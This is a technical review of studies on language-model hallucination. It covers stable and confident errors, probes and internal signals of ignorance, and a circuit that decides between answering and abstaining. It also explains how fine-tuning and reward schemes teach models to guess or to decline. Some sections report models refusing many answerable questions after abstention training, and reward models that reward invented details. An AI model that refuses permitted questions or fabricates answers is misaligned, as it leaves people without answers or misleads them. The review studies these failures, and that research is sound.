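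In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how stable errors change with model size. They took each model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more. They counted an error as stable if all 16 answers meant the same thing. In nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, unstable errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of stable errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Stable errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors.

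They then measured how well several methods separated each kind of error from right answers, using four models and two sets of questions:

| Method | AUROC, unstable errors | AUROC, stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
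| The same probe, plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Among the methods that need no training, semantic entropy did best on unstable errors, but it did worst of all the methods on stable ones. This follows largely from the definition of a stable error, since its samples all agree, while samples of a right answer sometimes disagree a little. Semantic entropy can therefore rank stable errors as safer than right answers, which gives an AUROC below 0.5. The probe's drop on stable errors is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. Stable errors also seem to look more like right answers inside the model than unstable errors do.

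A second model helps detect stable errors because models tend to make different ones. Llama 3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's stable errors. The second model reads the first model's answer, and the score from a probe trained on the second model's activations is combined with the score from the first model's probe. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters improved detection for a model more than twice its size.

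Tan and colleagues suggest widespread misconceptions in the training data as one possible cause of stable errors, though they did not establish the cause. A model trained on many repetitions of a myth can learn to repeat it as consistently as a fact. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Wrong answers had a mean entropy of 0.115, compared with 0.060 for right ones. The difference was too small to be of much use, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77–0.92 for probes.

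An error can also be stable for one wording of a question and disappear with another. Kim and colleagues asked Gemma and Llama models each question in 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and levels of randomness, and checked whether the models ever answered correctly. About ten paraphrases were enough to sort most errors reliably into those that disappeared in some version of the question and those that persisted in every version. Existing methods for reducing hallucination were much more likely to fix errors in the first group. Errors in the second were hard to fix even when the researchers supplied outside information. A wrong answer to every paraphrase doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, since another paraphrase might produce the right answer.

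### Errors made despite knowledge

If a model answers a question correctly in one context and wrongly in another, ignorance is a poor explanation for the error. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) finds that models often make such errors with high certainty, and calls these confident errors CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, extends the work to more prompts.

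*HACK* tested whether a model knew an answer by asking it the same trivia question six times, with three solved examples in the prompt. The model took the most likely tokens once and sampled at random five times. A question counted as known only if all six answers were right. Three models with 7–9 billion parameters knew the answers to about 66% of the questions in one set and 31% in another. In each set, they gave a mix of right and wrong answers to fewer than 6% of the questions.

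The researchers then asked the known questions again in different contexts. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, one prompt imitated a child asking for help with a school project. Another contained deliberate spelling mistakes and described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test. *HACK* added more ordinary prompts, including instructions to be accurate. These changes caused errors on 3–14% of the known questions. Llama 3.1 had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

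The new prompts also contained one solved example instead of three, which may have caused some of the errors. Whatever the cause, the models still had the right answers available. To test this, the researchers shifted the models' activations in the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. The shift adds no facts, so it should help only if the model already has the answer. It corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5–7% of the errors on questions the models had always got wrong.

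Both studies measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and that of the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of each. Using the natural proportions, in which wrong answers are rarer, would have lowered the cut-off and classed more errors as certain.

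In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, 10–40% of the errors on known questions were above the certainty cut-off. In *HACK*, the range was 9–43%, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. For the base version of Mistral on one set of questions, the share was 40% by first-token probability but 20% by semantic entropy. These are shares of errors, not of all answers, so at the *HACK* rates, a model that got 100 of 1,000 known questions wrong would make between 9 and 43 highly certain errors.

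First-token probability may overstate certainty when a right and a wrong answer start with the same token. In another example from *HACK*, Gemma 2 changed a correct "pentahedron" to "pentagon". If the two words share a first token, a high probability for that token doesn't show which word the model favours. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by comparing whole answers, and it still classed some errors as certain in every model.

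Some errors would exceed any certainty cut-off by chance, so the researchers checked whether the same questions led to high-certainty errors under different prompts. For the base version of Llama, they divided the number of questions that led to such errors under both of two prompts by the number that did so under at least one. With certainty measured by first-token probability, this overlap averaged 26%, compared with 5% for random samples of errors of the same size. Chance alone therefore cannot explain the high-certainty errors. But most of the questions led to a high-certainty error under only one of the two prompts, so rewording a question can often expose an error that looks certain.

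Simhi and colleagues also tested methods for making a model decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Methods based on uncertainty caught many errors overall but far fewer of those the model made with high certainty. Prompts asking the model to reflect on its answer did worst on these high-certainty errors. A probe caught them almost as well as other errors, and adding more of them to its training data helped slightly. These errors were therefore still partly distinguishable from right answers inside the model.

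### When the error rate has to be low

A few confident errors barely change an average score such as AUROC, but they matter a great deal to a system that must almost never be wrong. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) set target error rates between 5% and 30%. For each target, they used one group of questions to find the loosest threshold that met it, then checked the actual error rate on new questions.

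Suppose a system samples several answers to each of 100 questions, and for 50 questions all the samples agree. If 6 of those 50 answers are wrong, the system has a 12% error rate even when it answers only if all the samples agree. It can meet a 5% target only by declining every question.

Phillips and colleagues found something similar in practice. For Qwen3 4B on trivia questions, many answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, methods based on entropy could not get the error rate below 15% without declining to answer almost every question. When the target was stricter, the actual error rate stayed well above it.

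They then added a probe on the model's activations as it processed the question. The probe often gave different scores to answers that semantic entropy did not distinguish. The two combined usually ranked answers better than entropy alone and brought the actual error rate closer to the target. The better single signal varied by model. On trivia, semantic entropy had the higher AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B (0.88 against 0.81), and the probe did for Qwen3 4B (0.89 against 0.84).

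The combination did not reliably help semantic entropy meet its targets on the medical questions, which were the hardest. The models often answered these incorrectly, and Phillips and colleagues suggest that this made the probe's estimates less reliable. The probe also needs questions with known answers for training. The tests covered only short answers from models with 3–8 billion parameters, so the problem may be larger or smaller in frontier models.

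### What filtering leaves behind

Even when filtering works well, the remaining errors can look worse than the original ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 at 0.9 confidence (54 right, 6 wrong) and 40 at 0.3 confidence (12 right, 28 wrong). Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, since 54 of 60 is 90% and 12 of 40 is 30%. The system then abstains whenever confidence is below 0.5.

| | Answers everything | Abstains below 0.5 |
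|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 100 | 60 |
| Right answers | 66 | 54 |
| Wrong answers | 34 | 6 |
| Error rate among answers given | 34% | 10% |
| Mean confidence of wrong answers | 0.41 | 0.9 |

The filter removes 28 wrong answers and 12 right ones. It also more than doubles the mean confidence of the errors, from (6 × 0.9 + 28 × 0.3) / 34, or about 0.41, to 0.9. High-confidence errors rise from 18% of all errors to 100%, although there are six of them in both cases. The mean rises because the filter removes all the low-confidence errors; the model does not become more confident in any answer.

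The main effect on readers of the remaining answers is good, because a randomly chosen answer is now wrong 10% of the time instead of 34%. Removing the other answers doesn't change how reliable an answer at 0.9 confidence is.

However, the confidence score no longer helps the reader decide which answers to check. In the full set, checking the 40 least confident answers would have found 28 of the 34 errors. In the filtered set, every answer has the same score, so checking half of them at random would find about three of the six errors. Finding the rest takes evidence beyond the score, such as a reliable source or a second model. Asking the same model again in different words may help, but not if the error is stable.

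A filter can do harm if readers take it as a guarantee. Someone who used to check every answer and now checks none will miss all six errors, but someone who only ever checked the low-confidence answers would have missed them anyway. The 10% error rate holds only for questions similar to those in the example. On a subject where the model has learned many misconceptions, more of its confident answers could be wrong.

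The same effect can mislead researchers who compare models only by the confidence of their errors. Kim and colleagues point out that as models express uncertainty more often, the errors that remain are mostly confident ones. So a model that has learned to decline questions it is unsure about could appear more overconfident than one that guesses at everything. Further training can also make a model worse by raising its confidence in particular wrong answers. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by comparing confidence on the same questions before and after the change. In the example, the six remaining errors had a confidence of 0.9 all along.

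## Internal signals of ignorance that do not reach the answer

A probe can often pick out wrong answers from a model's activations, including errors the model repeats every time. One explanation is that many hallucinations are failures of control, in which the network carries a signal that it lacks the answer but still answers.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had to judge whether items were valid and replied "YES" in all 1,703 trials. Probes on its activations could still separate valid items from invalid ones. A constant bias toward "YES" can produce this pattern. Suppose the model's score for "YES" exceeds its score for "NO" by 5 on valid items and by 2 on invalid ones. The size of the gap perfectly distinguishes valid items from invalid ones, but the model always answers "YES" because that score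 is higher in both cases.

Probe results are only correlations. To test whether a model uses the information that a probe reads, researchers have to change the activations or remove parts of the network, then check whether the reply changes.

### Predicting what a model knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, defined two measures that researchers still use. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to the token "True" when it judges a proposed answer, here one of its own. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes any answer.

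"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested models with up to 52 billion parameters by measuring P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own proposed answer being true. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and this gap grew with model size. P(True) also worked better when the prompt included several of the model's other attempts for comparison.

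P(IK) required training. For each trivia question, the researchers sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, for example, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They attached a small output layer to the model and trained both to predict the label. On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86. The version trained only on trivia scored 0.93 on arithmetic, but 0.61 on completing stories and 0.62 on mathematical word problems.

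The score also responded to new information. P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the score's training had not used such articles. But a high P(IK) does not always indicate knowledge, because a model asked for a composite number would be right about 75% of the time if it picked randomly from 1 to 100.

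Training for P(IK) changed the whole model, so the results show that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not that the prediction was there beforehand. Probes avoid this problem by leaving the model unchanged. Azaria and Mitchell trained an early probe for truthfulness in 2023. Other groups then built probes for answerability (whether a question can be answered at all). According to *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), these groups found that shifting activations along the probes' directions changed how often models abstained.

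### Familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a more specific signal, one that shows whether a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into a sum of many directions, with only a few active at a time. Many of these directions match concepts that people can recognise.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In all four categories, one direction was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the known-name direction, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown-name direction.

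Strengthening the unknown-name direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every sampled question about unknown names. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Strengthening the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

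The strengthening experiments added activity about twice the normal size of the activations, so they mainly show what these directions can do. The removal experiment is better evidence of what they usually do. The researchers found the directions in the base model, but the same directions controlled refusals in the chat model, so post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

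The signal also affects recall. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, normally copy facts from a name to the end of the prompt. Strengthening the unknown-name direction made these heads attend less to the name, even a famous one. The signal was less strongly linked to what the model reports about itself. When asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, Gemma still leaned towards "Yes", and strengthening either direction shifted its answers only slightly.

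In 2025, interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, suggested a related mechanism in which the model declines to answer by default. Features that promote "can't answer" replies seem to be active in any conversation with a user, and features for familiar names switch them off. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name was unfamiliar, so the "can't answer" features stayed active and the model apologised. For Michael Jordan, the familiar-name features suppressed them and the model answered "Basketball". Artificially activating the familiar-name features for Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport.

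A model can therefore make up an answer when a name is familiar but the relevant facts are missing. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Its familiar-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made it decline to answer. In this case, the signal that controlled the reply tracked whether the name was familiar, not whether the model had the fact.

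These experiments covered only a few prompts and needed unusually strong interventions. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, so the mechanism is only part of the explanation.

### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Nguyen and colleagues studied questions that a model should decline but often answers. They tested ten chat models with 3–14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. In KUQ, the unanswerable questions have no definitive answer; in SQuAD 2.0, they come with a passage that does not contain the answer; and in MuSiQue, they lack a document needed for one of several reasoning steps.

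The researchers first collected tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence". They counted every other token as the start of an answer. Just before the model writes its first token, they calculated the margin

$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

where *z* is a token's raw score, *c\** is the highest-scoring answering token and *a\** is the highest-scoring abstaining token. If these score 12 and 9, the margin is 3, which makes the answering token about 20 times as likely as the abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

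The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91 across models and datasets. But it favoured answering for 27% of unanswerable questions on average, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Since the margin comes from the model's output scores, some of the signal reaches the output, but it is often too weak to change the reply.

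To find the parts of the network responsible, the researchers used the fact that a transformer adds up the outputs of its components. These are attention heads and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Each component therefore makes its own contribution, $v_k$, to the margin:

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x)$$

where κ collects a few remaining terms. Causal gating then works as follows:

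1. Give every component a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (on), and keep the model's weights fixed.
2. Adjust all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
3. Continue from there with added pressure to open every gate, and separately with added pressure to close every gate.
4. Ignore the components whose gates simply follow the pressure.

A component is "commitment-promoting" if its gate stays open despite pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stays closed despite pressure to open. These two types of components form the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

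Through most of the network, contributions pushed the margin towards answering, even on questions the model eventually declined. Those questions turned sharply towards abstention only after about 80% of the layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the push to answer builds up early and that the later correction often fails to overcome it.

They tested this by multiplying the output of each group of components by up to three:

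| Components amplified | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment-promoting | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting | 41.5% | 19.7% |

This confirms that the components affect the decision. It also shows that the models err in both directions, and that amplification mostly replaces one kind of error with the other.

When components were amplified to ten times their normal output or more, the effects became asymmetric. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components almost eliminated wrongly declined questions, but even when the abstention-promoting ones were amplified by a factor of 1,000, the model still answered many unanswerable questions. Transformers rescale their activations between layers, so at such extremes little remains except the amplified component's own direction. The researchers infer that commitment-promoting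 components can force an answer, while abstention-promoting ones cannot guarantee an abstention. The definition of the margin may explain part of the difference, because any token outside the list of abstaining tokens counts as an answer, even nonsense. A badly disrupted model will therefore tend to be counted as answering.

Removing the abstention-promoting components made models answer more often, as expected. Surprisingly, removing the commitment-promoting components also made them answer more often, and it lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.17, compared with 0.07 for the same number of random components. The commitment-promoting components therefore seem to carry much of the information that separates the two kinds of question.

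The researchers also trained a small neural network to decide when to abstain, using the contributions of the circuit's components. Its decisions were right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin. The same kind of network trained on random components from outside the circuit was right only about 69% of the time, no better than the margin. Accuracy also improved by an average of 6.9 points on two datasets outside the network's training data.

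Most of the 12.2-point gain came from declining fewer answerable questions, with the rate falling from 32.0% to 12.7%. If the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as the averages suggest, the share of unanswerable questions that models answered fell only from about 30% to 25%. The small network was also trained on labelled examples, whereas the margin used none. HaMI, an existing detector trained on full activations, averaged about 79%, so most of the improvement does not depend on finding the circuit.

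### A signal with a weak connection

In *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) also argue that models detect uncertainty but fail to use it. They compared 500 easy factual questions with 2,000 impossible ones and a third set that models usually answer wrongly. At each layer, they averaged the activations separately for the easy and the uncertain questions, then took the direction from one average to the other.

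The averages were far apart in later layers, but small shifts along this direction changed the output about as much as shifts in a random direction. Larger shifts had a clearer effect. In the late layers of Llama 3.2 3B, they changed the most likely next token 66% of the time, compared with 43% for random shifts. The researchers conclude that the signal is present but only weakly connected to the output. They also found that activations for uncertain questions split into many clusters, and take this as evidence that the models have no single "I don't know" state.

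In one experiment, Ruscio and Thompson added the missing connection between a model's internal signal of uncertainty and its answer. They trained a classifier to detect uncertain questions from activations in one layer, then used its output to raise the score of a token such as "unsure". In two base models with 3 billion parameters, the refusal rate on questions that models usually get wrong rose from 0% to 100% in one and 99.75% in the other.

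This shows that adding a connection can make a model decline, but it is weak evidence about how the models' own connection fails. Base models aren't trained to decline questions, so the initial 0% refusal rate is unsurprising. A large enough boost to "unsure" on every question would also produce 100% refusals, so the result is hard to judge without the refusal rate on easy questions. When the researchers pushed activations for easy questions towards the uncertain average, over half of Llama's outputs became repetitive loops, so the direction affects the output but does not simply make the model say "I don't know".

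Post-training may strengthen the connection without making it reliable. Ruscio and Thompson suggest that it weakens the connection further, but in their overall figures for Llama 3.2 3B, the output's sensitivity to the direction on impossible questions was higher in the chat version (0.547) than in the base model (0.073). That increase fits better with the Commit-Abstain results, in which the output scores of chat models distinguished the questions fairly well.

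### Reading the question or the model's knowledge

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how well a probe could do just by detecting which questions are hard. They fed each question to a separate text model with only 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on the result to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, without using Llama's internal states. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

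On the ParaRel dataset, this method scored 0.83 and a probe on Llama's own activations scored 0.89. Llama was much better at some subjects than others, so both could score well by recognising the subject. When the researchers used different subjects for training and testing, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.70. The probe's advantage roughly doubled, which suggests that it detects something about Llama's knowledge, but much less than its original score implied.

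Kadavath and colleagues found a similarly small effect when they compared two models trained on different data. The first model's P(IK) averaged 46% on questions that only it answered correctly and 41% on questions that only the second model did. The second model's P(IK) averaged 48% on questions that only it answered correctly and 41% on questions that only the first did. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, the two models should not differ in this way.

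Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question does not remove every shortcut a probe can use. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, correct answers usually reached their conclusion later than wrong ones. The paper's probe ranked pairs correctly 76% of the time when the wrong answer finished first, but only 52% otherwise.

A signal that a probe can read may also have no effect on the behaviour it seems to predict. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), probes could read a problem's difficulty from every layer of several reasoning models. Pushing Qwen's activations along the difficulty direction changed the probe's readings in later layers, but the model's reasoning stayed the same length.

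### One signal or several

The control account is simplest if a model has one general signal of ignorance that developers could connect to its replies. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) found evidence against a single signal in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*. They trained separate probes on 16 datasets in subjects such as trivia, science, mathematics and programming. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes predicted whether answers were right with 58–76% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best layer for each dataset.

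The probes' directions were nearly at right angles, and a probe trained on one dataset often performed close to chance on another. Probes trained on sets of mathematical word problems were an exception and often transferred to other such sets. Probes also transferred better between datasets in chat models than in base models, so post-training may make the signals more similar.

The failure to transfer is stronger evidence that a model has many separate signals of ignorance than the angles are, because two probes can read the same information from different parts of the activations. But it does not prove this, since each probe may have learned shortcuts specific to its dataset. Cohen and colleagues did not intervene on the directions, so their results do not show whether any direction affects the answers. Ferrando and colleagues found directions that worked across four categories, but they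 selected the directions for that property, and all four categories involved recognising names. The direction that controls hedging may differ from all of these.

### Unanswerable questions and missing knowledge

Seo and colleagues criticise SelfAware, one of the datasets that Nguyen and colleagues used to test their abstention network, because a model can recognise unanswerable questions just by understanding them. It can tell this way that no one can definitively answer "What is a happy life?", but to recognise that it doesn't know Adam Kalai's birthday, it needs information about its own knowledge. SelfAware's labels are the same for every model, however much that model knows.

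Nguyen and colleagues limit their claims to unanswerable questions, so their 27% is not an estimate of how many ordinary factual errors are failures of control. Some confident errors show no early internal warning, and a better connection between signal and reply would not prevent them.

Other experiments examine missing knowledge more directly. Ferrando and colleagues looked at questions about real entities that a small Gemma chat model had tried to answer. A direction in the model's activations just before the reply separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The same direction was active in text about undisclosed facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. This result is correlational, unlike their causal experiments on refusals.

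Ruscio and Thompson found that Qwen 2.5's activations for questions that models usually get wrong were much closer to those for impossible questions than to those for easy ones. This could mean the model treats missing knowledge much like impossibility. However, other AI models wrote the easy questions, while the questions that models usually get wrong came from public benchmarks, so differences in style or subject could explain some of the gap.

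A model may also have an answer that it cannot produce. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six models definitions and asked for the word each one defined. Given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, yet it chose the right word from four options. When the researchers added that the word began with "u", it produced "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts. Across the English words that models had failed to name, giving the correct first letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with trying again without it. However, the models may have used the letter to search for a fitting word instead of recalling one.

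Signals computed from the models distinguished failed from successful naming, and two of them were available before the model wrote anything. The models' stated confidence did no better than chance. The computed signals could be used to warn users that a name was unreliable, but they did not reliably show whether the model would recognise the right word. A system that declined to answer after every warning would therefore also give up on words that a small hint could have recovered.

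## How fine-tuning sets the default reply to unfamiliar questions

A model's activations can carry a signal that it lacks an answer without that signal affecting its reply. The reply depends heavily on fine-tuning. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that fine-tuning on unfamiliar questions teaches a model a default reply to questions beyond its knowledge. If the unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data were all paired with specific answers, the model gives a specific answer, which will usually be wrong. If they were all paired with "I don't know", the model gives that reply instead.

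### The blind guess

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 questions, and the model knows nothing about 400 of them. For the other 600, pretraining has already linked each question to its answer, so a little training is enough to bring the answer out. The 400 have no such link, and memorising them one by one is slow. But the model can reduce its loss on all 400 at once by learning what their answers tend to look like. Kang and colleagues call the result a "blind guess". Written *G*, it is

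$$G = \arg\min_{Q} \sum_{i \in U} \ell(Q, s_i)$$

Here *U* is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example *i*, *Q* is any distribution of replies, and $\ell$ is the training loss. The blind guess is the single distribution of replies that gives the lowest total loss across the unfamiliar examples. The formula does not include the question, so the model falls back on the same distribution for every unfamiliar question.

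When the targets are example answers, the best blind guess matches their frequencies. If 300 of 400 targets are "I don't know" and the other 100 are each a different name, the blind guess puts 75% on "I don't know" and 0.25% on each name.

The hypothesis assumes that the model has some signal that a question is unfamiliar, since otherwise it could not reserve the blind guess for unfamiliar questions. Fine-tuning then determines which reply the signal triggers.

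### Tests on Llama 2

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. Before fine-tuning, they measured the base model's familiarity with each question by giving it the question along with a few solved examples.

One experiment used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with options A to D. A question counted as unfamiliar if the base model gave the right option less than about 70% probability. One version of the fine-tuning data spread the target answers evenly over the four letters. The other kept that even spread for familiar questions but made the targets for unfamiliar ones half B and half C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C, even when the right answer was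 A or D.

The second test used short trivia questions from TriviaQA. The researchers sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then fine-tuned three models:

| Targets in the fine-tuning data | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Right answers throughout | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for every unfamiliar question, right answers for the rest | More replies of "I don't know" |
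| The same number of "I don't know" targets, placed at random | No change in how often it said "I don't know" |

The third model was trained on "I don't know" as often as the second, but its abstentions did not track which questions it could not answer. To teach a model when to abstain, the training data must therefore pair "I don't know" with the questions that model cannot answer, which differ from one model to the next.

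Reinforcement learning replaces target answers with rewards, so the blind guess becomes the reply that earns the most on average across unfamiliar questions. The researchers compared two reward schemes. Both gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but abstaining earned −3 in one scheme and 0 in the other. A model with probability *p* of being right earns, on average,

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

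for answering. If abstaining earns −3, answering pays whenever *p* is above zero. If abstaining earns 0, answering pays only when *p* is above 60%. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time and earns −1.75, which beats −3 but not 0. The results matched this arithmetic. On unfamiliar questions, models trained with the first scheme increasingly guessed, and models trained with the second increasingly abstained.

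Both sets of models started from versions that already abstained on 40–50% of questions. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model sometimes produces, so it would have no abstentions to strengthen in a model that never says "I don't know."

Kang and colleagues note that their account describes completely unfamiliar questions, but many real questions are partly familiar. They also fine-tuned each model for a single task, not as a general assistant.

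### Longer answers and reward models

A model asked for a biography may know half the facts, so "I don't know" is a poor target for the whole reply. A better target would include only the details the model knows, but writing such targets for every model takes a lot of work. Reinforcement learning avoids this work by scoring each claim in the reply. If a true claim scores +2 and a false one scores −3, including a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true.

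Training needs far more judgements of a model's claims than people can easily supply, so developers often use a reward model, a second model that predicts the score. Like the model it scores, a reward model lacks some knowledge and has a default for unfamiliar answers. Kang and colleagues found that reward models learned to rate unfamiliar answers as right when every unfamiliar answer in their training data was right, and as wrong when every one was wrong.

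Overrating does more harm than underrating, because it rewards the main model for inventing details. Overrating can also arise by accident. Suppose a developer trains a small reward model on replies from a stronger model, and many of those replies have high scores and contain true claims that the small model cannot check. The small model then learns to treat unfamiliar claims as likely to be true.

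Kang and colleagues' solution is to sample the replies from the same base model that will become the reward model. Facts that the reward model does not know are then also facts that the writer did not know, so claims about them are mostly false and come with low scores. They call the result a conservative reward model. They compared it with a standard one, trained on GPT-3.5's replies, on biographies and on plots of books and films:

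| How Llama 2 7B was trained | True claims in biographies | True claims in plots |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia sentences | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative reward model made at least as many true claims as the fine-tuned model and far fewer false ones, so it did not raise its share of true claims just by saying very little. It mostly dropped details that it would have got wrong. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show by Jim Henson, the fine-tuned model described a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. The other model said only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vague and still slightly wrong, since it was a television series.

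### Teaching a model to mark its doubts

Researchers had already begun training models to express uncertainty about questions the models couldn't answer correctly. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every training question once, then added "I am sure" to the targets for questions it got right and "I am unsure" to the others. After this training, LLaMA 13B refused 96% of questions with false premises, compared with 6% after ordinary fine-tuning, but the test included no questions that the model should have answered.

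*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) applied R-Tuning's method to Llama 3.2 3B and counted the right answers that the model marked "I don't know". The model marked 44% of its right answers this way on science questions, 50% on general questions and 75% on medical questions. One likely cause is that R-Tuning labels each question as known or unknown based on a single attempt. A question that the model gets right 60% of the time therefore has a 40% chance of being labeled unknown in the training data.

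The paper's alternative method samples five answers and adds the "I don't know" marker only if all five are wrong, which would happen about 1% of the time for the same question. It also gives more weight in training to questions the model knows well. The share of right answers marked "I don't know" fell to 4% for science, 11% for general and 22% for medical questions. Judging by the paper's figures, however, the model also marked fewer of its wrong answers, with the share for science questions falling from about 74% to 22%. Some of the improvement therefore comes from using the marker less often on right and wrong answers alike.

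*DeclineCraft* (2026) found a similar trade-off in models that answer from retrieved documents as well as their own knowledge. It tested two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, that had been fine-tuned to abstain using a method called Trust-Align. They became much better at abstaining when they should, but attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions. Without the training, the 3-billion-parameter model would have correctly answered 43% of the answerable questions it declined. If it had mainly declined questions it couldn't answer, its accuracy on the rest should have risen clearly, but it was 52%, compared with 50% before. The larger model's accuracy fell slightly. Both models were tested outside the setting their training was designed for, and under those conditions they behaved rather like Kang and colleagues' third model, which had learned to abstain but not when to do so.

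### Do new facts teach a model to guess?

Ordinary fine-tuning data often contains facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied how such facts affect PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They called a fact unknown if the model never produced it when sampled repeatedly under ten different prompts. When half the fine-tuning examples were unknown, the model learned them much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked at 43.0%, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. With further training, it also learned the unknown examples, and its accuracy fell to 38.8%.

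The researchers then replaced the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". The model now answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and further training no longer lowered this accuracy. At the best stopping point, the change cut wrong answers from 57 to about 22 per 100 questions and right answers from 43 to about 36.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know instills a habit of giving answers that its knowledge does not support. As evidence, they point out that the errors spread to other kinds of question. Training on unknown locations, for example, could lead to errors about who founded a company.

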